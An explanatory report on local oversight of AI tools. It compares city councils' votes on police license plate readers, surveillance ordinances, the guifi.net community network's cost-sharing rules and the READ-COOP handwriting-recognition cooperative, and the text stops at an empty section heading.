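# Local Oversight of AI: Lessons from Community Networks, Cooperatives and City Governments

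## Community networks, cooperatives and city oversight of AI

Local oversight of AI is the attempt to give people a say over the AI tools that others use on them or around them in their town, workplace or profession. They may have that say through a body they elect, such as a city council, or through an enterprise they own. The idea has precedents. Residents have built and run their own internet networks since the late 1990s, rural customers in the United States have owned electric companies for far longer, and over the past decade a number of American cities have made their police ask the council before acquiring surveillance equipment. Local oversight covers the use of AI tools, while the training of the largest models is left to other forms of control.

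### A vote in Los Angeles

In October 2026 the Los Angeles City Council had to decide whether the police could test thirty license plate readers on streetlights in the west San Fernando Valley. The readers are cameras that use machine vision to record passing vehicles, so that officers can look up where a car has been or get an alert when a stolen one passes. Axon Enterprise, which sells equipment and software to police forces, offered the cameras free for three months. The Board of Police Commissioners, an appointed body that oversees the department, had approved the pilot on September 22.

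The council voted 10–4 on October 6 to take up the board's decision, as the local news site MyNewsLA reported in *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026). Two weeks later, at a meeting of its public safety committee, Councilman Hugo Soto-Martinez asked the police how many cameras the department would install, where, and who would have access to the data. According to *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026), Commander Randy Goddard replied that the system does not recognize faces or identify drivers, and that an alert is not probable cause, so an officer must first verify the plate and confirm the vehicle's status through an independent source. State law forbids the department to share plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. The committee voted 3–2 to recommend a veto.

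On October 27 the full council considered Soto-Martinez's motion to send the pilot back to the board. He wanted an outside audit of how the police and other agencies had used plate data, board oversight of any sharing beyond the department, and tighter limits on the number of staff with access. The motion got nine votes to six but needed ten to pass, so the pilot went ahead (*Divided LA Council Moves Ahead with ALPR Pilot Program*, 2026; Rainey, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*, 2026). Bob Blumenfield, who voted against the motion and whose district was to get the cameras, said his constituents had been asking for them and that the districts on either side already had them. Traci Park, who also voted against it, pointed to the department's trouble recruiting officers. Eunisses Hernandez, who supported the motion, said that the promised oversight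 policies did not exist and that the cameras could endanger immigrant families.

Nine of the fifteen elected council members were not enough to block the pilot. Under the city charter, as quoted in a June 2026 motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2026), a board's action becomes final unless two thirds of the council vote to bring it before them. A local column, *The LA Charter That Keeps on Giving*, adds that the council may veto such an action but may not amend it, which would explain why Soto-Martinez had to try to send back the whole pilot to get three conditions attached to it.

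The council got most of its information from the department that wanted the cameras. Even the scale of the program was hard to determine from outside. MyNewsLA reported thirty cameras, while *LAPD's ALPR Pilot Program Put On Hold by City Council* (Jany, 2026), a Los Angeles Times story, described an agreement that would allow hundreds to be deployed.

### Networks, cooperatives and commissions

A community network is internet or phone infrastructure that its users or a local non-profit build, own and run. The survey *Community Networks and Sustainability* (2017) covers fifteen of them, including guifi.net in Catalonia and Zenzeleni, a solar-powered network that university researchers started in 2013 with the rural South African community of Mankosi. Most began with one to ten people, usually with strong political or cultural motives. Some died out once commercial broadband reached their area.

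Zenzeleni is also a cooperative, an enterprise that its members own and govern on the principle of one member, one vote. In an ordinary company, an investor with 51 percent of the shares can outvote everyone else combined, but a cooperative member who has put in half the money still has only one vote. Cooperatives can hold many kinds of assets, including data. *From Community Network to Community Data* (Fendji Kedieng Ebongue, 2025) gives the example of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative through which individuals control their own health data. A platform cooperative runs its main business through a website or app. READ-COOP, for instance, runs a European service that turns scans of handwriting into text.

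An advisory commission is a body of appointed residents that reviews a technology and makes recommendations but does not decide. Sacramento's police commission is one. In 2022 it proposed changes to the city's policy on military-style police equipment, and the council adopted only part of its advice on supply levels, CapRadio reported. The Los Angeles board is also called a commission, but its decisions are binding unless ten council members vote against them. It also sets police policy, and the office of Los Angeles Council District 13 (Soto-Martinez's district) objects to leaving that power with unelected people. The office, which is a party to the dispute, reports in *No LAPD Reform, expanded City Council, or significant charter changes* (2026) that the council voted 8–6 in the summer of 2026 against asking voters to give the council that power, two weeks after backing the proposal 10–5.

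### Members, users and people affected

Whoever sets up an oversight body has to decide who belongs to it. The obvious candidates are often different people: members, who hold a vote; users, who operate the tool or act on its output; and people affected by the tool, whether or not they have heard of it.

In a community network, the owners, the users and the people harmed by failures are nearly the same group, because the households that own the antennas also use the connection. MIDATA comes close too, since its members are the people whose health data is at stake. The groups overlap less in a ride-hailing cooperative owned by its drivers, because passengers depend on the app but have no vote. Some cooperatives respond by becoming multistakeholder cooperatives, which give votes or board seats to several groups, such as drivers, staff and customers.

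Users, members and the people affected overlap least in the case of plate readers. Police officers use them, and everybody who drives down the road is affected. The closest equivalent to a membership is the Los Angeles electorate, which leaves out commuters from other cities, residents without citizenship and seventeen-year-olds with new licenses. Drivers can avoid a streetlight camera only by taking another street, whereas a household can decline to join a network with little consequence. The people affected also disagree with each other, and Blumenfield's constituents who want the cameras may well live near the families Hernandez worries about.

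### Why most local bodies rent their AI

Deployment means using an AI tool on real people or cases, rather than developing it. In Los Angeles, Axon supplies the license plate readers, a subcontractor installs them, and the police deploy them using the city's light poles and power supply. Most local bodies that use AI also deploy tools supplied by a vendor. Building a plate reader takes engineers, a very large collection of labeled images and steady maintenance. A single city would have to pay for all of that to serve one department, while a vendor can spread the cost over hundreds of customers.

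*Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026), a comparison of thirty government AI systems, reports that governments rely heavily on private vendors, which widens information gaps and limits transparency, independent auditing and public accountability. It adds that local governments, which have limited capacity, often fall back on informal and inconsistent checks. Both points come from its review of earlier research rather than from the thirty cases, so they are better read as the common view among scholars than as measured findings.

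A customer that rents a tool can drop it fairly easily. The Los Angeles police stopped working with another vendor, Flock Safety, in July 2026, and three days later the board suspended the deployment of Flock's cameras pending more oversight and public input, according to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026). Changing a rented tool is harder, because the customer usually cannot inspect or rewrite the vendor's software and has to negotiate changes through the contract. Jany reported that the proposed Axon agreement had terms on data ownership, limited use and regular audits. Axon would decide anything the city left out of the agreement.

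Some tools are donated, which gives a council less reason to ask whether they are worth having. In January 2026, the Los Angeles City Council adopted a committee report on plate readers that the Los Angeles Police Foundation was donating for the Wilshire area, according to the Los Angeles City Clerk's *Official Action of the Los Angeles City Council* (2026). But Soto-Martinez's district turned down donated plate readers in November, two weeks after he lost the vote on the pilot, and began looking at cameras without plate-reading technology, according to LAist's *LAPD’s plan to install license plate readers on Western Avenue hits roadblock* (2026).

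Community networks are very different from rented AI, because their participants contribute and share the cables and antennas and operate the network themselves. *Community Networks and Sustainability* describes a closer parallel, the municipal network, such as the public WiFi of many European cities. There a public body defines, funds and oversees the service, and private companies operate it. A city that wants to learn from the history of local internet should probably look at municipal networks first, even though community networks have attracted more enthusiasm.

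### The four oversight powers

Oversight of a deployed tool comes down to four powers, and a body may well have one of them and lack the others:

- To see what the tool does. This requires an account of what it records or predicts, who uses the results and how often it errs, preferably from someone other than the seller or the department that wants it.
- To decide in advance whether it is used. The refusal has to bind. An advisory commission can influence this decision but does not hold the power.
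- To check it in use, by means of logs, audits or counts of errors.
- To correct or stop it, which covers changing the rules, putting right a wrong result for a particular person and ending the contract.

By this measure, the Los Angeles council had little power. It could see what the police told it in committee, but an independent audit, which would have told it more, was among the conditions that failed. It could decide only with ten votes. The board that had approved the pilot was also responsible for checking it. Councilman John Lee, who supported the cameras, asked the commissioners to audit the results before any expansion, including which outside bodies had direct or indirect access to the data. The board could also stop a deployment, as it had with Flock. Correcting individual errors was left to the police, because the officer who receives an alert must verify it. Drivers had none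 of the four powers except through their votes at the next election.

Cities distribute oversight powers differently. In Albany, California, the city council could refuse a contract. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that the council rejected a new contract in September 2026, even though it would have reduced the number of cameras, and that the old Flock contract expired that week.

A council can also impose oversight when it approves a contract. Oklahoma City's council renewed its Flock camera contract in August but put oversight conditions on the company for the first time (Smothers, 2026, *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*). The vote was 5–3 and came after police disclosed two cases of misuse by officers (Frank, 2026, *Oklahoma City renews Flock surveillance camera contract despite privacy concerns*).

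Seattle combined three of the powers for its police video cameras. The city adopted a written surveillance impact report, and the council authorized a pilot in named neighborhoods on the condition that the council evaluate the results (Seattle City Council, *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills*, 2025).

### How far the older cases carry over

Nearly all of these examples, like those in the wider record, involve the police. Most evidence on city oversight of AI concerns surveillance tools that use machine learning, largely because some cities have a surveillance ordinance, a local law that requires public review and a council vote before an agency acquires surveillance technology. Such laws produce written records of oversight. 10News' *SD City Council says SDPD can keep using controversial surveillance technologies* describes how San Diego's council once spent nearly six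 hours on 54 police technology policies.

The best-documented city oversight deals with surveillance and enforcement tools, which may not be typical of how cities use AI. In Dedyaev's thirty cases, surveillance and enforcement are most typical of the federal government, while cities tend to use AI to streamline everyday operations and handle residents' requests. He chose his cases for comparison and does not claim that they represent all government use.

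The evidence on cooperatives is thinner still because few of them run AI, so the case for or against them rests partly on inference from networks, electricity and other older technologies. Lessons about how many members vote and whether managers come to dominate a board seem safe to apply, since these should depend more on people than on the product. Lessons about technical review carry over less well. A network's ducts, cables and masts last for decades, but a vendor can change an AI model overnight, so a careful review before purchase may no longer describe the tool a year later.

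### Three views

Some argue that people oversee AI best when they own it. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lina Srivastava calls for long-term investment in cooperatives, arguing that shared ownership and democratic control lead to accountable decisions. *Building a Solidarity Ecosystem for AI*, published in the same journal after a 2025 conference on cooperative AI in Istanbul, takes up the same theme. Others favor elected councils and binding ordinances like Oakland's, which can protect people who don't belong to a cooperative or community network. Skeptics think neither kind of body can really oversee AI, because vendors hold the necessary knowledge and higher levels of government often make the final decision.

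Much of the disagreement is about facts. Ownership gives members control only if enough of them take part, and Fendji Kedieng Ebongue notes that engagement and control become harder to maintain as a cooperative grows. An ordinance works only if the council can understand what it is voting on and the agency under review does not steer the review. The skeptics' case depends on how often agencies do steer their own reviews, how readily states use preemption (laws that bar or override local rules), and whether a local refusal changes anything in practice. San Diego's council voted unanimously in November 2026 to end its use of Flock (PANA, *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock*, 2026), five months after a majority had voted to keep it. In Los Angeles, the board that suspended Flock's cameras in July approved Axon's ten weeks later.

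## The case for control by members who own the system

People who favor member ownership argue that it lets members change a tool that works badly. When a customer or resident complains, the company that controls the tool decides whether to act. A group that owns the software and employs the people who maintain it can change features, prices or data rules without asking anyone outside.

*The artificial intelligence cooperative* (Terras, Anzinger and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for member ownership and control through the example of READ-COOP, the European text-recognition cooperative. Its members vote at an annual meeting, hear from staff every month and can write to the developers on any working day. The paper contrasts this with Google, which it says offers the public a feedback form with one question. It also quotes Trebor Scholz, a professor at the New School in New York, who sees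 platform cooperatives as an answer to the "extreme lack of workplace democracy" in the digital economy. The best-known example is probably the Drivers Cooperative, a ride-hailing company in New York City. In October 2024 a directory of platform cooperatives listed 638 in 53 countries.

Other supporters think of AI as a commons, a resource shared by a group that makes and enforces its own rules for using it. Mannan, Pek and Papadimitropoulos (2025), in *The cooperative governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treat the text-recognition models of Transkribus, the platform READ-COOP runs, as such a commons. They use the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work to suggest rules for Transkribus and for future cooperatives that run AI. On this view, legal ownership is not enough, because a group can ruin something it owns by letting everyone use it and nobody pay for it.

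Katzman (2025), in *Governing AI Proactively*, begins with older traditions of economic democracy. He studies how Mondragón, a federation of worker cooperatives in the Basque Country, and groups in Detroit's food justice movement anticipate the effects of AI on their own people and design rules that fit their values. Katzman wants communities to have power while the technology is still being developed, which he calls anticipatory governance. Much AI policy starts later, by sorting tools according to risk. His three-page paper proposes a framework, so evidence on what ownership achieves has to come from elsewhere.

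Most of the evidence for member control comes from two organizations. Guifi.net, the Catalan community network, has two decades of experience with shared rules but does not run AI. READ-COOP runs AI, but Terras and colleagues searched for a year without finding another cooperative that openly develops and hosts its own AI platform for others to use.

### Guifi.net's license, foundation and contracts

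Guifi.net began in 2004 as a way to reach remote parts of Osona, a county in Catalonia, that ordinary internet providers did not cover. Volunteers put up antennas, village councils paid for some of the larger ones, and small local firms started connecting households for money. The network's rules came later, mostly in response to problems. *Making Community Networks Economically Sustainable* (Baig, Dalmau and colleagues, 2016) describes how those rules work. Three of the paper's six authors worked for guifi.net's own foundation, so it is an insider's account.

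Everyone who joins guifi.net has to accept a license that makes the network open, meaning anyone may know how participants built it, and free, meaning nobody may discriminate over access. The license also makes the network neutral, so participants can extend it with any technology and send any kind of data over it, including for profit. According to IRTF (2014) slides, whoever joins must also extend the same rights to others on the same terms. A household that puts up an antenna therefore can't benefit from the network while closing off its own part.

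In 2008 the participants set up a non-profit foundation, which gave the project a legal identity and allowed it to register with the telecommunications regulator and deal with public bodies. The foundation also chairs the process for revising the rules, and Baig and colleagues argue that whoever does this job must have no conflict of interest.

The license was not enough once companies began to earn a living from the network. Some did poor work, which damaged the whole project's reputation. Then competition on price became so fierce that companies could not afford to maintain equipment that volunteers and taxpayers had mostly paid for. The foundation responded by requiring anyone who makes significant use of the network to sign a legally enforceable contract. Signatories must join the "compensation table" for their area, a regular meeting where they agree how to share costs.

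The contract also requires operators, the companies that sell service over the network, to use a standard bill that shows how much of the payment goes to the commons. In 2016 a fiber customer contributed €17 toward building the network and €6 toward maintaining it, while a WiFi customer paid €4 toward each. Every month the operators send the foundation a list of what they have collected, and the foundation compares it with the spending they declare. An operator that will not pool its network assets with the others must pay a cash penalty.

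### Settling what operators invest against what they use

The compensation system addresses the problem of one operator paying for a new mast that another fills with traffic. Without compensation, it makes sense for each company to let somebody else build.

Each participant declares what it spent on the shared network during the period, and the participants measure how much each has used it, for instance in terabytes of traffic through a particular router. A participant's balance is its share of total spending minus its share of total use, multiplied by total spending. In the example below, which uses invented figures, three operators, A, B and C, share a network with the foundation, which declares only the cost of running the settlement.

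| | Spent | Share of spending | Traffic | Share of traffic | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | €1,000 | 50% | 6 TB | 30% | +€400 |
| Operator B | €600 | 30% | 5 TB | 25% | +€100 |
| Operator C | €300 | 15% | 9 TB | 45% | −€600 |
| Foundation | €100 | 5% | 0 TB | 0% | +€100 |
| Total | €2,000 | 100% | 20 TB | 100% | €0 |

In the table, the network cost €2,000 and carried 20 terabytes, so each terabyte cost €100. Operator C used €900 worth and spent €300, so it owes €600. In guifi.net, an operator like C pays into an account held by the foundation, and one like A gets a credit that it can reinvest in the network. Installers, who have no monthly income from customers, settle in cash.

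The system gives operators a reason to exaggerate. Suppose A declares an extra €200 that it never spent. The apparent cost of a terabyte rises to €110 and A's credit rises from €400 to €540, mostly at C's expense. If A had really spent the €200, it would have got back only €140 of it. Baig and colleagues found that declared spending was high in every area in its first year, which they attributed partly to an irrational belief that declaring more benefits the operator. Declaring more does benefit an operator who invents the spending, which is why the checks matter. In the Bages area, declared spending per node (a connection point such as an antenna) was €5.80 per month in 2014, when there was a dispute over the accounts, and €1.37 in 2015. In Osona it was about 50 cents in both years.

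Baig and colleagues conclude that a community should design its rules for the worst case instead of counting on goodwill. They also report that volunteers tend to dislike the paperwork. By 2016 the system covered only the busiest areas, where conflicts had already appeared.

### Ostrom's principles and guifi.net's rules

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom studied groups that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for long periods, in some cases centuries. She found that many of these resources had lasted, although many economists expected shared resources to collapse because each user gains by taking more while everyone shares the damage. She identified eight features of the ones that survived and called them design principles. Ostrom won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. Presenters from guifi.net named her as their inspiration in slides published by the IETF (2014).

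| Ostrom's principle | Guifi.net's nearest rule |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries: who may use the resource, and where it ends | Anyone who accepts the license may join. Heavy users must also sign the contract |
| Rules on use that fit local conditions and match what people put in | Each area's compensation table sets its own criteria, and operators pay according to use |
| Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them | Signatories meet at the table, and the foundation runs an open process for revising the rules |
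| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Monthly lists, declared expenses and public data, which the foundation checks |
| Sanctions that start small and grow with the offense | A cash penalty for operators that do not pool their assets |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A conflict-resolution procedure, along with the meetings themselves |
| Outside authorities let the group make its own rules | The foundation is registered with the regulator, and local councils take part in the network |
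| In larger systems, smaller bodies nested within bigger ones | Area tables under a single license and foundation |

The match is weakest on boundaries and sanctions. Ostrom's farmers could turn strangers away, but guifi.net deliberately keeps its network open to all, and the IRTF slides list free riding and congestion as the two main threats to it. The settlement system compensates by charging heavy users instead of excluding them. Baig and colleagues mention the cash penalty but no scale that rises with repeated offenses. They say that resolving serious disputes like the one in Bages takes education, social skills and technical expertise. They also credit the settlement system with ending old quarrels, including one between two companies that had enough customers to endanger the project and eventually merged.

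The third principle, participation, is the most important for local oversight. A household that buys service from an operator has rights under the license and can become a participant by building part of the network. But the people at the compensation table are those who invest in the network, maintain it or sell service over it. Control by "users" in guifi.net therefore means, for many practical purposes, control by the operators under a foundation's oversight.

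Of the four oversight powers, guifi.net's participants are strongest in seeing and checking. They can find out how the network is built, and the foundation publishes the settlement data on its website. They can also correct an operator's conduct through the contract. They have deliberately given up much of the power to decide in advance, because neutrality means that nobody may refuse a technology or a lawful use. That seems right for a network, but people who want a say over an AI tool, such as a plate reader or a hiring system, usually want to be able to rule out a use. Guifi.net's experience is therefore more helpful on how to share costs among people who don't trust each other than on how to judge what a tool is for.

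### Guifi.net today

Guifi.net has grown well beyond the often-repeated figure of over 16,000 active nodes, reported in *Bottom-up Broadband Initiatives in the Commons for Europe Project* (Barcelo, Bellalta and colleagues, 2012). By December 2016 it had more than 32,500 nodes and served more than 60,000 people and over twenty internet providers, according to APC (2017). Growth had slowed by August 2018, when the network had more than 35,000 nodes, according to GISWatch. That is the newest dated count, so the present size is uncertain.

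The network is still running. The foundation's *Transparency* page has accounts up to 2024, and CATNIX, the Catalan internet exchange, reports that guifi.net combined its two connections to the exchange at one site a year after adding capacity.

The people who run Guifi.net have changed, though. According to eXO's *Guifi.net* (2019), a talk by a group that builds part of the network, the number of volunteers was falling, and 90 percent of the professional providers were for-profit companies, while 10 percent were associations or cooperatives.

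In an undated notice, *Continuïtat de la Xarxa de Comuns a la Comarca d'Osona*, the foundation later said that one such company, Goufone, was ending its wireless service in Osona, where guifi.net started. Goufone had used the commons network since its beginnings. Some customers lost their connections, and many got the impression that their only option was Goufone's own fiber. The foundation accused the company of exploiting a common good in order to privatize it.

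The notice mentions no penalty. The foundation asked Goufone to hand over maintenance, looked for other companies to serve the area and promised resources for anyone who could not find a provider. Users and local councils in neighboring Lluçanès decided to renew the repeaters, which relay the signal, and run a shared connection themselves.

The invented example shows why such an exit hurts the remaining operators. If C moves its customers to its own network and the others go on spending as before, €1,700 of costs is spread over 11 terabytes, and the price of a terabyte rises from €100 to about €155. Operator B, which had a credit of €100, now owes about €173. The contract can require an operator to pay for what it uses but not to stay. Still, the people of Lluçanès had masts, a license and a foundation to fall back on. A town that rents software has nothing comparable when a vendor withdraws,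 and supporters of ownership see that difference as a large part of its appeal.

### READ-COOP's origins and legal form

Transkribus specializes in historical documents. Users can correct the text it produces and train a model on a particular hand or style of writing. Terras and colleagues trace the platform to two European Commission grants. The first, of €2.4 million, ran from 2013 to 2015 under the Polytechnic University of Valencia. The second, of €8.2 million, began in 2016 under the University of Innsbruck. When it ended on June 30, 2019, the platform had over 20,000 registered users and no obvious source of income.

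Günter Mühlberger, who led the second project, had already suggested a cooperative in his grant application. He argued that a cooperative tries to serve its members instead of maximizing profit, and that nobody can speculate in its shares because they can be transferred only at face value. Twelve founders, including universities, individuals and a company, signed the founding documents on July 1, 2019. They set up READ-COOP as a European Cooperative Society, which requires at least five founders from more than one EU country and €30,000 in capital. READ-COOP has to earn a profit like any other business, but it reinvests the profit in the platform. It is also hard to sell because every co-owner would have to agree, according to Terras and colleagues.

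Income from members covers only a small part of the costs. Most users pay for credits or subscriptions to process their pages, and large archives commission big transcription jobs. In October 2024 READ-COOP employed 36 people, the equivalent of about 21 full-time jobs. This matters for the argument about ownership because the cooperative has its own engineers, who can carry out what members ask for. For the newest recognition engine, they adapted a published model, TrOCR, and trained it on documents that members supplied.

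An individual joins the cooperative by buying one share for €250 and paying €62.50 a year, and gets one vote. Institutions pay €1,000 for their first vote and can buy up to five for €5,000. They can buy more shares to support the cooperative, but get no more votes. This departs somewhat from the principle of one member, one vote, but the cap stops a rich institution from taking over. In October 2024, private individuals made up 45 percent of the members and held 10 percent of the shares. Universities, libraries and archives held 56 percent of the shares.

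Members vote at general meetings on changes to the statutes and policies and on financial matters. A board of two to five directors, at least two of them employees, manages the business and appoints the executive directors. Staff decide on particular features and consult members through monthly online meetings, interviews, tests of early designs and a members-only discussion channel.

### How many of READ-COOP's members take part

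Terras and colleagues give the attendance at each annual general meeting, counting members who sent a proxy as present:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 55 | 87 | 113 | 147 | 209 | 255 |
| Members at the meeting | 34 | 49 | 41 | 58 | 61 | 75 |
| Attendance | 62% | 56% | 36% | 39% | 29% | 29% |
| Votes in the room, as a share of all votes | 82% | 69% | 54% | 51% | 36% | 41% |

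The reported average attendance is 42 percent, and the average "voting rate" is 55 percent. Both figures somewhat overstate current participation, because averaging across years gives the tiny 2020 meeting the same weight as the much larger 2025 one. Attendance across all six meetings combined is 37 percent. The voting rate is the share of votes represented in the room and does not show how many people voted on any motion. It is higher than attendance every year, presumably because institutions with several votes are more likely to come.

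The share of READ-COOP members who attend has halved while the number attending has doubled. This could reflect decline or healthy growth that attracted less committed people, and the figures fit either explanation. Terras and colleagues compare READ-COOP with a survey of British consumer cooperatives, in which 95 percent or more of members took no part in governance. The comparison is limited because most of those societies were far bigger and sold groceries. Low turnout in many American electric cooperatives is a similarly limited comparison, since their members often joined simply because they needed power. READ-COOP's members chose to join, and many depend on the product for their work. Perhaps 30 percent attendance is about what one should expect from a small professional body.

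Many more people use Transkribus than own it. In October 2024 it had 227 members and about 235,000 user accounts, or roughly one member for every thousand accounts. Some accounts are surely dormant, and an institution with a single membership may have dozens of staff using it, so the ratio overstates the gap among serious users. Anyone can join, but the membership fee is a real cost for a student or hobbyist who can try the service on free credits. Non-members can write to the help desk and attend the user conference, but they can't vote.

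In the autumn of 2023 the researchers also surveyed members and received 34 responses, from 29 percent of private members and 21 percent of institutional ones. More than half of the respondents had joined in the cooperative's first eighteen months, so they were probably keener than the average member. Thirty-two of the 34 said membership made them feel engaged, and 27 saw a significant difference between the cooperative and other technology providers. One member wrote, "I am part of it and I have a say on its program." Another thought the meetings sometimes felt like marketing events.

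Seven people gave the discount on credits as a reason for joining, and seven said they wanted to support the platform's development. Only three said they had joined to influence its future direction. When asked what institutions gain from membership, 30 of the 34 mentioned the discount.

Thibault Clérice, a researcher at Inria in France who reviewed the study for the journal, took up this point. He asked what is left of the argument about cooperation if people become members for the discount, much as they would pay for a subscription. Scholz, the other reviewer, found it almost unbelievable that the paper's first version gave a figure of 84 percent for participation in monthly meetings, since large cooperatives often count 10 percent as a success. That figure came from the survey, so it described the keenest members.

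In reply, the authors used the minutes and audit records to add the attendance table. They reported that between 50 and 75 members, about a quarter of the total, came to each monthly meeting in 2024. They also pointed out that only 21 percent of survey respondents gave the discount as a reason for joining, and argued that survey response rates are now generally around 10 percent. The minutes are much better evidence than the survey and answer Scholz's objection, but they don't fully answer Clérice's, since a member can attend mainly to find out about prices and new features.

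### Whether members have changed the AI

Members have had some influence on the product. Andy Stauder, then managing director of READ-COOP, said the cooperative collected members' views on the new pricing system and the move from a desktop program to the web, and took them seriously. Staff show members sketches of new features before programming them, and members also helped with the new logo. In response to user demand, READ-COOP created a subscription for teams and a version that runs on an institution's own servers.

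None of these examples involves members refusing an AI feature or voting to change how a model works, and Terras and colleagues describe no such vote. A vote may not have been needed, because staff who talk to members every day may drop unpopular ideas before anyone has to vote on them. But commercial software companies also test designs on customers and add subscription tiers when customers ask for them. The study does not compare READ-COOP with its competitors, which the authors say would be worth doing, so it is hard to say how much of the members' influence comes from ownership.

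A change in the terms of service is a sharper test of members' control. Clérice noted that until 2024 the terms allowed users to export the models they had trained, although he believed the export function had never existed. READ-COOP then removed the clause, apparently without telling users. He asked how this fitted with the paper's emphasis on transparency. The published reply defends keeping the models closed but does not discuss the clause, and the paper reports no vote on it. It is unclear whether members knew about the change. At least one member objected to the wider issue, complaining in the survey that "you don't own the model data."

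Closed models limit what members can see. Members get financial information, news from staff and published error rates, but neither they nor outsiders can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The cooperative also does not disclose which documents trained most of its models. Terras and colleagues reply that a larger company could copy anything READ-COOP published and drive it out of business. Member ownership does not resolve this dilemma for an AI cooperative that depends on sales.

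A user who doubts a transcription can easily check it against the image of the page beside it. READ-COOP reports an average character error rate of about 5 percent for handwriting. Clérice observed that this figure comes from documents used during a model's development and not from a separate test, so errors on unfamiliar handwriting may be more frequent.

Members have the power to decide in advance, both individually and collectively. Each archive decides whether to use Transkribus on its own documents, and members can vote to change the policies, though they have apparently not used this power to block a feature. They also have some practical leverage because the cooperative depends on them for training data. Dutch archives, for instance, supplied much of the 18 million words used to train one of the specialist models for Dutch. Members can also correct errors in their own transcripts,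 retrain a model or leave. If they leave, they can take their documents and transcripts but not the models they trained.

### How far READ-COOP can serve as a model

Eight of the nine people who wrote the READ-COOP study are members of the cooperative, and most sit or have sat on its board. The ninth is a doctoral student with Transkribus as an industry partner. The authors disclose these ties and argue that only insiders could have written the history. They did not answer the survey. Clérice reviewed the first version of the paper and did not approve it, finding that it read at times like an advertisement and did not show that the cooperative structure had caused the platform's success. He disclosed that he helps develop a competing tool, eScriptorium. Scholz had reservations about the first version but approved the revised one.

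Clérice's main objection is that cooperative ownership may not explain READ-COOP's success, since any company in its position might have prospered. Transkribus was the first service that let historians use handwriting recognition without setting up their own machines. Once it had a lead, research teams brought in their partners, and because users can't move their models off the platform, switching became difficult. The authors accepted much of this and now say that READ-COOP may be an outlier. Its competitors include general-purpose language models, which can also read handwriting, and the cooperative has no investor to turn to if it runs short of money.

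Scholz, though a leading advocate of platform cooperatives, was even firmer, calling READ-COOP successful but "an aberration" that could not serve as a blueprint, because hardly any cooperative begins with a €10.6 million grant and a university behind it. The paper therefore suggests that public funders who pay to develop an AI tool could ask researchers to consider a cooperative when the grant ends, since the expensive part is already paid for. That seems sensible for specialist tools, but it would not help a town that wants control over a product that a company has built and owns.

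Terras and colleagues cite research by Henry Hansmann, who studies the ownership of firms, and others showing that cooperatives tend to succeed when their members want much the same thing. Archivists and historians all want accurate transcriptions at a low price. Residents of a neighborhood with license plate readers may want opposite things, and issuing them shares in the system would not resolve that disagreement.

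Even READ-COOP is moving into areas where the people affected are not its members. It recently received a grant from the Gates Foundation to transcribe Nigerian healthcare records that exist only on paper. The hospitals or health officials who handle such records could buy shares and vote. Patients could too, at €250 each, but in practice any say they have over the tool will come through their clinics or their government.

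## The case for control by city ordinance

People who want elected local government to oversee AI point out that it represents residents without requiring them to join. A resident of Oakland, California, has a say in what the city buys without paying for a share or even knowing that a particular tool exists. The council decides whether to sign contracts, and residents who dislike its choices can elect a different council or sometimes change a decision before the next election. In 2025 Austin gave up its license plate readers after residents campaigned against a contract the council had approved two years earlier, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the cameras.

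The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) turned this view into a model law. Since 2016 it has campaigned for surveillance ordinances under the name Community Control Over Police Surveillance. By 2021 twenty-five jurisdictions had passed some version of the model law, according to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026). Somerville, Massachusetts, adopted an early and weaker policy that required the mayor's approval. Privacy SOS, a site run by the ACLU's Massachusetts branch, called it the first in New England and said it "mustn't be the last."

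Oakland's organizers care most about the duty to respond. The Oakland Privacy Coalition wrote, in guidance that the city adopted into its privacy principles, that accountability takes "more than serving as a passive receptacle for feedback." Pandey and Saxena quote the line in a study of 22 documents from Oakland, Detroit and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since 2016 Allegheny County has used an algorithm to score families when somebody reports suspected child maltreatment. The county called community engagement a priority and counted six meetings about the project. The stakeholders it named were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents shows that any family whose records go into the tool took part.

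No law specified whom Allegheny County had to consult, so the county could choose. In Oakland, the council must hear from a commission of residents before it can approve a surveillance tool. Pandey and Saxena think this legal difference is the main reason Oakland did better than the other two places. They relied on a close reading of official wording, which is a good way to find out what a city must do but not what difference those requirements make.

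### How a surveillance ordinance works

Most surveillance ordinances follow roughly the same sequence, though the details vary by city. This version is closest to the ACLU's model and Oakland's law:

1. The department that wants a technology writes an impact report, which covers what the technology records, where the department will use it, what it costs and whom it might harm. A proposed use policy sets out who may search the data and how long the department keeps it. This step gives the council and the public the power to see, although the account comes from the department that wants the tool.
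2. In cities that have an advisory commission, its members question the department and make a recommendation. They can see more than the council has time to.
3. The council holds a public hearing. Residents get the documents beforehand and a chance to object, so this step also concerns seeing.
4. The council votes. Without its approval the department may not buy or use the technology, which gives the council the power to decide in advance. It can also approve with conditions.
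5. Every year the department reports on how it used the technology, with whom it shared data, and any complaints or violations. This is the power to check. The council can then change the policy or withdraw its approval, which is the power to correct or stop.
6. Residents can sue a city that breaks the ordinance. This gives them part of the power to correct, and they don't need the council to use it. A lawsuit mostly enforces the procedure, since a judge is unlikely to redo the council's weighing of benefits and costs.

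The fourth step changes what happens when a council is divided. The license plate reader pilot in Los Angeles went ahead although nine of fifteen council members had voted to send it back. Under an ordinance like Oakland's, the pilot would have needed eight votes in favor, and it would have had six if members had voted the same way.

The vote's early timing also matters. Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or a council vote, years before the city passed an ordinance of its own. Once a department has trained its officers on a tool and solved cases with it, a council that wants to refuse the tool has to take it away from them.

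### Oakland's commission and its ordinance

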